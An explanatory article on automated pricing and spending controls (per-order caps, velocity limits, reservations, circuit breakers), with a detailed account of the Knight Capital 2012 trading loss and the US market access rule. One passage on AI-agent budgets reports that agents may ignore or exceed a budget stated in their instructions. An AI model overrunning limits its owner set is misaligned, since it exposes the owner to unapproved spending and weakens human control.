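# Hard limits, sanity checks and circuit breakers on automated pricing and spending

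## The kinds of limit and what each can stop

Computer programs set prices and spend money in many markets without a person approving each step. Trading firms use them to buy and sell shares, online shops to reprice goods, and advertisers to bid for space on web pages. AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks for someone, can now shop and pay too. Any of these programs can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anyone notices, so their owners, the businesses they deal with and regulators put limits on them. Other software enforces these limits by refusing an action, slowing the program down or stopping it.

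Much of the vocabulary comes from securities trading, where exchanges and regulators have had to write exact definitions, but card payments, phone billing and cloud computing use the same five devices. The first four limit the price or size of one action, the rate of actions, a running total, and total exposure, which is everything the owner could still lose, including through outstanding orders and promises. The fifth halts activity when the state of the whole system looks wrong.

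### One fault, several limits

Take a program that buys household supplies. Its owner has capped each purchase at $50 and set a budget of $500 a week. A fault makes the program place a $40 order every second.

The purchase cap never triggers, because each $40 order is within it. With no other limit, the program places 3,600 orders in an hour and spends $144,000.

A limit on single actions, by contrast, is good at catching one absurd order. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes a maximum order size (the "fat-finger" limit) and a price tolerance, which rejects an order priced too far from a reference price such as the current market price. A price tolerance is a sanity check, a test of whether a number is plausible, and it catches errors that a cap on size lets through. The US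 Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave an example in the Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010): someone means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders come to $4,000 and the mistaken one is for fewer shares, so any cap on quantity or value that allows the intended order also allows the mistaken one, but comparing the order's price with the quoted price would reveal the error.

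A per-order limit checks each order separately, so it can't stop a program stuck in a loop from sending order after order, or catch a large order split into small ones. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the European Union's securities markets authority, therefore asks firms that split orders to also check the total of the pieces against the original order, in case the splitting program loops.

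A velocity limit caps the number or total value of actions within a stated period. A limit of five orders an hour would stop the faulty program at $200 in the first hour, but it would allow another $200 every hour after that, for a total of $33,600 by the end of the week. On its own, a velocity limit mostly gives somebody time to notice the fault.

The weekly budget does better, stopping the program at $480, eleven seconds after the first order, because a thirteenth purchase would bring the total to $520. A budget that renews every week is strictly a velocity limit with a long period, and the renewal can let a program spend two allowances in quick succession. The payments company Stripe lets businesses issue cards with spending limits, and according to its *Issuing spending controls*, all date-based periods start at midnight UTC, so a program that goes wrong just before midnight can use up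 one day's allowance and then the next day's within a minute. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, avoids this by adding up spending over the preceding 24 hours and over the preceding seven days at each request.

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when some measured quantity crosses a threshold, and it comes with a set way of resuming. On exchanges the quantity is usually a price move. FIA describes pauses of a few seconds after a sharp jump, and longer ones of a few minutes after a wider move, for instance 5% or more from the previous settlement price. Inside a single firm the quantity can be repetition. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the European rules on automated trading, requires firms to disable a trading system after a pre-determined number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff switches it back on. With that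 number at five, the faulty program stops at $200, just as it did under the velocity limit, but this time it stays stopped. (The trading firm Knight Capital had no automatic stop in 2012.)

### Exposure, reservation and overshoot

The $480 figure depended on the budget check counting each order the moment the program placed it. Suppose instead that the check counts only settled payments, and that settlement takes 60 seconds.

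The total stays at zero for the first minute because no order has settled yet. The twelfth order goes out 11 seconds after the first and settles at second 71, bringing the total to $480, and the check then blocks the next purchase. By then about 71 orders, worth $2,840, have gone through.

The overshoot is the amount spent beyond a limit before the limit takes effect, here $2,340. It is roughly the rate of spending multiplied by the delay ($40 a second for 60 seconds is $2,400), so a smaller budget hardly reduces it. An owner who cut the weekly budget to $200 would still overshoot by more than $2,300. A shorter delay, a slower program or a different way of counting can reduce the overshoot.

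Delays like this are common. Stripe tells its customers that spending totals can lag behind purchases by up to 30 seconds. With a 30-second delay, the faulty program would get 41 orders, or $1,640, past a $500 limit.

A check can instead measure exposure, which includes outstanding orders. After twelve orders the program has settled nothing, but it has $480 outstanding, so the check refuses the thirteenth. Trading rules adopted this approach some time ago. *Resilience of Trading Systems* tells firms to include every order in the calculation immediately after sending it. FIA wants limits on a trader's position to include working orders, which are orders in the market that have not yet found a counterparty. The SEC, in the Federal Register, rejected a proposal to count only completed trades because a fast program can build up exposure very quickly.

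Software usually does this with a reservation, which sets aside part of the budget before an action starts so that nothing else can use it. Prepaid phone service is an example. *Diameter Credit-Control Application* (Bertz, Dolson and Lifshitz, 2019), an internet standard for real-time charging, defines credit control as four steps: check that credit is available, reserve it, deduct the cost when the service is complete, and refund any reserved credit the customer did not use. In a long session, the network reserves a first portion and requests more while the service is running. Authorization holds on payment cards do a similar job.

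A reservation works only if checking and reserving happen as one step. If two copies of the buying program both find that $40 is left before either has reserved it, both will spend the same $40. Wang prevents this by having the software process no other request between the check and the reservation. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software layer beneath AI agents, also distinguishes a preliminary check, which can reject an operation that will not fit but sets nothing aside, from a reservation, which does.

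The system also needs a rule for when to release reserved money, because an order that gets no response may or may not have gone through. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation if the action certainly never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. This errs toward spending too little, as a limit should.

A reservation can tie up more money than the purchase needs, because the final price is often unknown at the start. If the buying program must allow for delivery charges, it might reserve the full $50 for each $40 purchase. It could then have only ten orders outstanding, not twelve, until some of them settled. The problem is severe for AI services, where the price of a request depends on how much text the model produces. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) tested a tool that reserves money before every call to a language model. The tool's default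 estimate set aside four to six times the actual cost. A more exact estimate brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds to each call. Reservations also cover only the costs that someone foresaw. Stripe notes that tips and fees can post after a purchase and carry a card past its limit.

### Hard and soft, before and after

The limits discussed so far are assumed to be hard, meaning that they block an action automatically and the person or program under them cannot override them. A soft limit warns or asks for confirmation but lets the action go ahead. ESMA does not count a block as hard if a trader or the trading desk can lift it, or if a trader can get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA also recommends soft limits at lower thresholds, and suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as retyping the order details.

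The best numbers on how people treat hard and soft limits come from hospitals. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate, have hard and soft dose limits in almost exactly this sense. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions and found that clinicians overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Of the infusions that staff reprogrammed after an alert, 68% followed a hard limit, but the study counted every hard-limit alert as a successful correction, which makes this figure less reliable. The researchers work for Baxter, which sells pumps. Many alerts concern doses that the clinician has good reason to raise, so an override is not always a mistake.

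Soft limits can prevent some mistakes even when people override most of the alerts. *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* covers more than 370,000 infusion starts in one neonatal intensive care unit. It reports that staff overrode 79% of soft maximum alerts but changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after one. The hard limits stopped only 160 attempts, but some of those were for 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. This is a reasonable picture of how the two kinds of limit divide the work, with soft limits handling the many doubtful cases and hard limits the few that nobody should be able to override.

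A soft limit works differently on a program than on a person, because there may be nobody to read the warning. If the program is an AI agent, the agent itself can receive the warning. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what AI agents consume, describes soft enforcement as stating the remaining budget in the agent's instructions, and adds that agents may ignore or exceed that figure. Its hard enforcement halts the agent at a threshold.

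A hard limit also can't stop anything that bypasses it. On the pumps, staff could skip the dose-checking software and program the infusion by hand, and they did so for about 4% of infusions, for whatever reason. Wang sets an equivalent condition for his payment protocol, whose guarantee doesn't hold if an agent can reach the function that signs payments without passing through the limits.

Controls differ in timing as well as hardness. A pre-trade control applies to an order before it reaches the market, and any purchase can be checked the same way. Monitoring raises an alert about what has already happened. If the owner of the faulty program relies on an e-mail alert and reads it ten minutes later, the program will have spent $24,000. The owner can then use a kill switch, which stops the program and cancels its outstanding orders at once but doesn't reverse orders that have settled. Khan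 likewise complains that budget alerts for AI agents reach people only after the agent has paid for the call.

Monitoring is still useful because it can cover more activity than a single checkpoint can. FIA argues that credit limits, which cap what a customer could come to owe a broker, should be applied after the trade, because a customer may trade through several brokers and none of them can see all of that activity when an order is placed. The SEC took the opposite view in the Federal Register and required brokers to apply credit limits before the order goes out. The SEC's position is safer for a program that can spend $40 a second through one checkpoint, but FIA's objection applies when spending runs through several channels at once. ESMA adds that a monitoring alert can lead a firm to withdraw an entire algorithm, whereas a block stops one order.

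### Four choices behind every limit

Whoever sets a limit has to decide what it measures, against which reference, who may change it, and what happens at the threshold.

Some quantities are easier to cap than others. *Agent Contracts* rates limits on the number of calls an agent makes as fully enforceable and limits on cost as only approximate. Wang keeps a separate total for each currency without converting between them, so an agent with budgets in two currencies has no overall cap.

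The reference can be a fixed number, like the $50 in the example, or it can move. Exchanges accept orders or trades only within price bands, which are ranges around a reference price, and they recalculate the bands as the market moves. A moving reference lets genuine price changes through, but the reference itself can be wrong. FIA warns that bands become outdated in thinly traded products. It also asks trading firms to test incoming price data for age and plausibility, because a bad data feed would distort both the order and the check on it.

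Changing a limit usually requires the involvement of someone other than the party under it. ESMA wants risk management and compliance staff involved in any revision of a hard limit. *Resilience of Trading Systems* lets a firm submit an order that its own controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk function has verified it and a designated person has authorized it. In Wang's protocol, an agent can ask for a higher limit, but its human owner has to confirm the change with a fingerprint or face scan. If nobody has set a limit, FIA says that systems should refuse the order, while Stripe gives a new card a default limit of $500 a day.

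When a limit is reached, the software may reject the single action, hold it for review, pause all activity for a while, or shut the program off until a person restarts it. Whichever it does, it has to allow actions that reduce exposure. FIA insists that a limit on message rates should never reject a request to cancel an order, because a firm in trouble needs to send those requests.

### Too tight or too loose

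Every setting of these limits is a tradeoff between blocking legitimate business and letting errors through. Lowering the purchase cap from $50 to $30 would stop the faulty program at its first order, but it would also block every honest $40 purchase. Raising the weekly budget to $5,000 would mean the owner never has to think about it again, but a faulty program could then spend $5,000 in a week.

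FIA, whose members include trading firms and brokers subject to such limits, cautions exchanges against order-size limits that are too restrictive. The SEC conceded part of the point in the Federal Register. Some trading strategies place many orders and expect only a few to execute, so counting every open order in full can greatly overstate what the firm stands to lose. The SEC therefore let brokers discount open orders by the likelihood that they will execute, provided the brokers keep checking the accuracy of their estimates. Discounting leaves more room for ordinary trading but reopens a little of the gap that counting open orders had closed.

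Soft limits can also trigger too often. The infusion pumps that Souza and colleagues studied gave one alert for every three infusions, and at that rate people learn to dismiss them without reading. ESMA asks firms to record how often each control triggers and to use the figures when they revise the settings. A limit that triggers daily is probably too tight, but one that has never triggered may be either well placed or far too high to catch anything.

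## Knight Capital, 2012: a trading firm without an automatic stop

Knight Capital Group, a share-trading firm in Jersey City, had several kinds of limit in place when its software went wrong on 1 August 2012, but none could block orders that its own order router created by mistake. The router kept sending these orders for about 45 minutes, which cost Knight more than $460 million. Five days later, the firm had to sell a controlling stake to investors who rescued it.

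Knight filled orders for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, and handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Most of what outsiders know about the accident comes from the SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

### Old code on the eighth server

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) planned to start a new program for small investors' orders on 1 August. The SEC approved it only on 3 July, so trading firms had four weeks to adapt their software. They were used to such changes. Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, counted 35 changes to the exchange's trading rules that year, including three on the day of the accident.

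Knight's part of the work was in SMARS, its automated router. SMARS received a "parent" order from elsewhere in the firm, such as an order for 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled the parent. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had not deleted it. Knight planned to delete it so that the flag would switch on the new code instead.

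Power Peg originally had its own limit. A counter added up the shares traded for each parent order, and the function stopped sending child orders when the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code, to use it for something else, and didn't retest Power Peg. After that, any order that reached Power Peg would produce child orders without end, but none reached it until 2012.

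Staff began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, so it still had Power Peg. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg. The defective code processed 212 customer orders, which SMARS turned into millions of child orders. These led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares.

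That is about 19,000 executions for each customer order and 1,500 a second. Each execution averaged only about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of a single order would not have stopped the trading.

Knight ended up with unwanted shares in 80 stocks, a net long position of about $3.5 billion. In the other 74 stocks, it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, having sold shares that it would have to buy back.

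Orders on this scale moved prices. The SEC found that in 37 of the stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by more than 10%. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) reported that shares in Wizzard Software rose above $14, from a close of $3.50 the night before. Knight was buying at prices that its own buying had raised. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012) reported that the losses seem to have come when the firm sold the shares back at lower prices. The exchange cancelled the trades in only six stocks, according to IEEE Spectrum's *“Technology Issue” Roils Stock Market*, so Knight had to honour nearly all of its trades.

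### Why the controls did not act

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders came before the point of failure, in the customer interface, the order management system and the system for filling orders inside the firm. The 212 parent orders were valid, so they correctly passed these checks. The error arose later, in SMARS, which sent its orders straight to the market.

The SEC gave an example of a check that would have suited this point in the system, which was to compare the orders leaving the router with the orders that had entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 50,000, this check can detect the error without any information about prices or capital. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it had no way to send that information to SMARS.

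One price check did cover child orders. Knight capped a parent order's limit price, the worst price at which it could trade, at 9.5% beyond the best market quote when SMARS received the order, and the child orders inherited the cap. The cap didn't apply to orders that arrived before the open and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 parent orders were of this kind. Even if the cap had applied, it would have restricted only the price of each trade, so SMARS could have kept buying any number of shares within 9.5% of the starting quote.

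Some trading groups at Knight had position limits, but these ignored outstanding orders, so they understated the firm's exposure. Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that would automatically block orders. It did know how to build an automatic stop, since certain strategies in one trading group shut down by themselves when they passed their profit-and-loss limits, according to a footnote in the SEC's order.

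The limit that came closest was on an internal account, the 33 Account. Among other things, this account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The unwanted trades were of that kind, so they piled up there from the start. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which adds long and short holdings instead of netting them. But the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order, and it didn't work even as a soft limit because no warning went out when the account passed it.

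Knight relied on staff to watch PMON, a monitor that showed positions after trades had taken place. Senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account at the open. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember that the maximum was $2 million. It also fell behind when volume was high, and its reports that morning were inaccurate. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

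Knight had received an earlier warning. From about 8:01, flagged orders for pre-market trading triggered automated e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's system sent 97 of them to a group of employees before 9:30. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

The software engineer John Allspaw asked on his blog, Kitchen Soap, whether the system had sent such e-mails before, whether the recipients had any reason to trust them, and whether the text gave them enough information to act on (*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, 2013). The SEC's order doesn't answer these questions.

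### About $2.5 million a second

The long and short positions add up to $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes. At that rate, the 33 Account would have passed its $2 million limit in roughly 0.8 seconds.

This calculation uses Knight's net position in each stock at the end, which leaves out shares that Knight bought and then sold again, so the true rate of trading was higher.

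It also assumes an even pace, which is certainly wrong. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, compared the exchange's total volume that morning with the average of the previous seven days. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute and 116% above by the third, and the gap peaked at 9:58, when volume was six times greater. Knight's program apparently started slowly. If its pace in the first minute was a twentieth of the average, the account would have taken about 16 seconds to reach $2 million, still too fast for a person watching a screen to react.

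Knight lost about 7% of its final positions. If the program had been stopped at $2 million in positions, losing the same percentage would have cost Knight about $140,000.

An automatic block would have let positions exceed the limit somewhat. They were growing by $2.5 million a second, or nearly $150 million a minute, so a block that relied on PMON's late reports might have let through hundreds of millions of dollars.

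### The response

The exchange noticed the trouble before Knight understood it. Floor officials called the firm at about 9:35, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to locate the problem in their systems, and the exchange called several more times before deciding to shut the firm off.

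A kill switch triggered at 9:35 would have prevented most of the loss. If Knight built up its positions at an even pace, it held about $740 million of them by then, which implies a loss of around $50 million. The real figure was probably lower because the positions grew slowly at first. Traders at other firms told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that they were bewildered, since trading firms normally have such a switch. One former high-speed trader called even a minute or two "an eternity".

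Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. The trouble had begun on the day the new code went live, so they removed that code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had usable Power Peg code, and incoming flagged orders now activated it there too. If SMARS spread its orders evenly, the share of flagged orders reaching the defective code rose from one in eight to all. The SEC concluded that removing the new code made the problem worse but did not say when the staff did it, so people outside the firm can't tell how much of the loss it caused.

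Most engineers would first try going back to the last working version, as Allspaw pointed out on Kitchen Soap. At Knight this went wrong because the earlier version worked only as long as no order carried the flag. The SEC's criticism was more that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in a serious incident, and that its technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

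Disconnecting from the market is a harder decision than it looks afterwards, because the firm stops serving its customers and the fault may turn out to be small. Allspaw (2019) compared Knight with the NYSE, which chose to halt trading for about three hours in July 2015 after finding a technical fault. He and three colleagues thought the exchange deserved praise for accepting a sure loss to avoid a worse one, which he calls a "sacrifice decision". A newspaper opinion piece mocked the exchange for stopping over a "plain-vanilla" glitch. Staff who expect blame either way will tend to look for more information first, and at Knight each minute of delay cost about $10 million. With a threshold set in advance, staff don't have to make that decision under pressure, though someone still has to choose the threshold.

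### A smaller loss ten months earlier

Knight had a similar but less expensive accident in October 2011. It used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday. Its software generated quotes from the test data, which cost Knight nearly $7.5 million.

In response, the firm restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after receiving an execution, and added a check of the test data to a recovery checklist. The second change is quite a strict circuit breaker, but it protected only one system at one desk. The SEC found that Knight hadn't asked more broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders or might be relying on stale data.

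Knight's formal reviews had the same gap. In 2011, before the SEC's market access rule took effect, its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. This kind of review could find faults in those controls but couldn't identify missing ones. The department didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON couldn't block an order. The staff involved concluded that the firm complied with the rule.

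### Rescue, merger and penalty

Knight first put its loss at $440 million. Knight Capital Group (2012) later reported a trading loss of $457.6 million, or $461.1 million including related costs. The firm's revenue for the second quarter was $289 million. Its shares fell 32% on the day of the accident and another 63% the day after.

Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012) shows equity of about $1.5 billion at the end of June, enough on paper to absorb the loss, but only $365 million in cash. The firm also depended on short-term funding that lenders could withdraw from one day to the next. Knight Capital Group (2012) told its shareholders that the loss had caused a crisis of confidence and liquidity that threatened its ability to keep operating.

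Six investors, among them the trading firm GETCO, the broker TD Ameritrade and the investment bank Jefferies, put $400 million into Knight on 6 August. In return they received preferred stock convertible into about 73% of Knight's common stock. The exchange's rules normally required a shareholder vote, but Knight used an exception for firms in financial danger because its audit committee judged that waiting might ruin the company. Knight and GETCO merged in July 2013 to form KCG Holdings.

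In a company filing quoted in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight said that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their regulatory capital requirements at all times, but the SEC's order refers to "significant net capital problems".

Knight settled with the SEC in October 2013, agreeing to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the accident had cost it, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls and software development. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the law firm WilmerHale's note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. By then, exchanges on both sides of the Atlantic had begun building ways to cut off a malfunctioning firm, as Flanagan (2012) described in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*.

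### Would a capital threshold have saved the firm?

People who write about Knight tend to blame either the careless installation or the missing limit, and the SEC's order supports both views. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. It also faulted Knight for having no capital threshold that blocked orders.

Allspaw distrusts this sort of finding. He argued on Kitchen Soap that listing what people failed to do doesn't explain why their actions made sense to them at the time, and that the order contains almost nothing from the engineers involved. He doubts that a second reviewer guarantees safety, and cites the Space Shuttle's software, in which reviewers still found gaps although NASA was spending $100 million a year on maintaining it. He skipped the SEC's findings on capital thresholds, saying they had little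 value for explanation or prevention.

A commenter on the post, "JC", disagreed, arguing that the SEC had prescribed the right control two years earlier when it required an independent check at the gateway to the market, and that no amount of good software practice could replace it. Allspaw replied that the rule requires "appropriate" thresholds, and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers about what that meant.

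His reply is fair, because the benefit of a threshold depends on its level and on what it measures. At the end of June, Knight owned about $1.6 billion of shares and had sold short another $1.3 billion, so its ordinary gross positions were about $2.9 billion. A firm-wide limit on gross positions would have to be higher than that. If Knight had set it a quarter above the ordinary level, SMARS could have added about $725 million before the block, for a loss of roughly $50 million at the same 7%. A limit at twice the ordinary level would have allowed a loss of about $200 million. These rough figures are probably too high, since smaller positions would have moved prices less.

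Knight could have survived a $50 million loss. It had lost $35.4 million in May 2012, when Nasdaq mishandled Facebook's first day of trading, and had stayed in business. It is much less clear whether Knight could have survived a $200 million loss, which would have been more than half of its cash.

Some thresholds would hardly have helped. A limit on the firm's net position (longs minus shorts) would have counted only $350 million at the end of the 45 minutes, because the two sides nearly cancelled out. A limit on losses might have triggered late, because shares that Knight had just driven up would have seemed to hold their value until it tried to sell them.

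The $2 million limit on the 33 Account was far tighter than any firm-wide threshold could be, and it applied to nearly the right quantity. Making it a hard limit could have disrupted normal trading, though, because the account held positions from several sources. The SEC didn't report how often the account came near $2 million on a normal day. If that happened often, an automatic stop would have kept interrupting a router that handled at least 1% of all US share trading, and Knight would probably have raised the limit. Even a hard limit of $50 million would have cut the loss to a few million dollars.

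JC's argument about the size of the loss is therefore the stronger one. A second technician would have prevented this accident and cost less than any threshold, but would not have helped with the test data in October 2011. A limit at the gateway works whatever the cause, even if nobody has thought of it.

Allspaw's doubts about software also apply to the limit. The share counter in Power Peg was a hard limit, and it would have stopped each of the 212 orders once that order was filled. Knight disabled the counter by accident during a routine code change and didn't find out for seven years. A capital threshold inside SMARS could have failed in the same way. This is a reason to put the check in a separate system that the router can't bypass, and to retest it whenever either system changes.

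## The US market access rule and what it requires before an order is sent

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the market access rule, in November 2010. Brokers had to comply from July 2011, about a year before Knight violated it.

Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so everyone else has to trade through a broker. Normally a customer's orders pass through the broker's systems before reaching the exchange. By 2010 some customers, especially fast traders, were saving time by sending orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Traders called this "naked" access when nobody checked the orders. The broker was legally responsible for every trade but might not know what its customer was doing, and some brokers took the customer's word that controls existed.

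The SEC (2010) calculated that if a faulty program sent 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, and nobody noticed for two minutes, it would send 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

The rule ended naked access by requiring automatic checks before any order reaches the market. It applies to brokers with a direct connection to an exchange or an alternative trading system (a private platform that matches buyers and sellers), and it covers both their own trading and their customers'. It doesn't apply to the customers themselves, or to brokers that reach the market only through another broker.

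### What the broker has to block

The first of two financial requirements in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) is that brokers reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds "in the aggregate". Credit thresholds apply to each customer, and capital thresholds apply to the broker's own trading.

"In the aggregate" means that a customer's limit covers all exchanges combined. The SEC gave the example of a customer with a limit of $1 million and access to five exchanges. The broker may set a separate limit of $200,000 at each, but it can't raise one on the grounds that the customer hasn't used another. The total then can't pass $1 million, even if the five checks never communicate. However, a customer who trades on only one exchange gets only a fifth of the limit. A single shared total would avoid this, but every check would have to consult it before letting an order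 through.

The total also leaves out some of a customer's trading. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) considers a customer with a $5 million limit who also trades futures, or deals directly with a dealer off the exchange. The broker should take that activity into account when it sets the limit, but it doesn't have to count those orders against the limit. So a customer can be well within the limit and still owe the broker far more than $5 million.

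Second, the broker must reject erroneous orders. It has to check price and size, either order by order or over a short period, and look for duplicates. Mistaken duplicates are hard to identify because a program that buys a large holding in small pieces may send many identical orders on purpose. Some firms asked the SEC to drop or loosen this check. The SEC kept it and told brokers to take each customer's trading patterns and order history into account.

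All of this has to happen before the order goes out. Firms asked whether they could instead send a bad order and immediately cancel it ("chase and cancel"), or scramble it so that the exchange couldn't process it. The staff said no, partly because an order that reaches the exchange might execute before the cancellation arrives.

### Who may change the limits

The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled its own limits "would be policing itself", while the broker bore the immediate financial risk of every order.

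In practice, only the broker can raise a customer's limit during the day. The broker may buy its software from an outside company or use an exchange's tools, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and the broker can't rely on the supplier's word alone for that. An affiliate of the broker can't have control either. The staff did not forbid a broker from installing its checks on a computer at the customer's premises, but warned that the broker would have to keep verifying that nobody there had tampered with them.

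The one exception is that a broker may delegate some legal compliance checks, such as whether an investment suits the final customer, to another broker that knows that customer better. It cannot delegate the financial limits, and it remains responsible for everything it does delegate.

The rule is much less explicit about who controls the limits inside the broker. At Merrill Lynch, senior managers of the business units chose many of the thresholds that restricted their own units, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. Customers had no say in these figures. The limits were hard but high, with most orders in one unit capped at $250 million and between 5 million and 25 million shares.

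To keep people inside the firm accountable, the rule requires an annual review of the controls and an annual certification by the chief executive that the controls comply with the rule. Signing gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions, but it can't make up for a poor review. The SEC found that Merrill's certifications for 2013 and 2014 themselves violated the rule.

### How high is too high?

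The rule requires "appropriate" thresholds but gives no figures. In 2014 the SEC's staff declined to provide any and left the amounts to "reasonable business judgment". A broker should be able to show why it chose a threshold, how that threshold meaningfully limits the broker's potential losses, and how the broker checks that it is still suitable. The staff also allowed a broker to raise a limit after that limit has blocked an order, provided the broker considers the circumstances and records its reasons.

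Enforcement cases give a better idea of when a limit is too high. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reported a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so a single order could equal 63 days of trading. Merrill's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and Anadarko Petroleum shares fell 99% before recovering within seconds. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule. It cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

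J.P. Morgan Securities had similar trouble with limits that weren't tailored to the individual stock. FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA* describes five bad orders from 2019 to 2021. In one, a client wanted 50 shares at a limit of $4,765 each but entered an order for 4,765 shares at the market price. That turned a purchase of about $240,000 into one of nearly $23 million. The firm's lowest caps on a single order were 100,000 shares and $25 million, so even those would have let the order through. A market order also has no limit price to compare with the quote, so the simplest sanity check can't be applied.

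The firm's duplicate-order check triggered only after more than 50,000 messages for the same stock, side and quantity within two seconds, and it counted each connection to an outside venue separately. In March 2020 one of the firm's algorithms sent over 80,000 orders in less than a minute using out-of-date prices. Spread evenly over a full minute, that is about 2,700 orders every two seconds, far below the threshold. All the orders came back unfilled because their prices were too far from the market.

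Regulators have in effect measured brokers' price checks against the exchanges' published guidelines for "clearly erroneous" trades, which are trades so far from a reference price that the exchange may cancel them. If a broker's price check is looser than the guideline, it will let through orders that lead to such trades. J.P. Morgan's limits were generally looser, and the firm had no documented reason.

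The same comparison appears in a case covering conduct up to April 2026. TD Securities, which had taken over the broker Cowen, paid $85,000 to the exchange Nasdaq Texas, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*, which doesn't name the firm but matches the case, gives the settings for the firm's price and volume checks. The price check allowed 5% on shares above $50, where the exchange's guideline was 3%. The volume check allowed orders of up to five times a stock's average daily volume, a limit the firm later cut to 30% of that volume.

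The two accounts disagree about the firm's disciplinary history. FX News Group reports none that is relevant. FindKnowDo reports that the firm's predecessor settled with four regulators in September 2023 over the same volume check and the same unsupervised soft limits, and that it told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them but failed to do so. If FindKnowDo is right, the earlier settlements did little to change the firm's behaviour.

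### What examiners still find

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the US brokers' self-regulatory body, examines firms for compliance with the rule. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still has a chapter on it, *Market Access Rule*, more than 14 years after brokers first had to follow the rule. The faults described in the chapter are mostly basic, though FINRA gives no figures for how common they are.

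Some firms can't give a reason for their thresholds. Others raise a customer's limit for the day and never restore it. FINRA recommends a process for returning limits to their original values, and a regular review of any software that resets them automatically.

Firms also exclude some types of order from their price checks, including aggressively priced orders, which seem the most likely to need checking. In the Nasdaq Texas case, Cowen had not applied its price check to orders that clients amended electronically, so a client could enter a sensible order and then change it into a bad one. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes an accidental exclusion. A broker paused customer orders above 40% of a stock's average daily volume but exempted orders it routed internally. A coding error labelled one trading algorithm as internal when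 it was sending orders to public markets. In January 2023 an order to sell 140,000 shares, almost four times the daily average, bypassed the check, and the price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute. The order was worth about $18,000 at the starting price, so no plausible cap on order value would have caught it.

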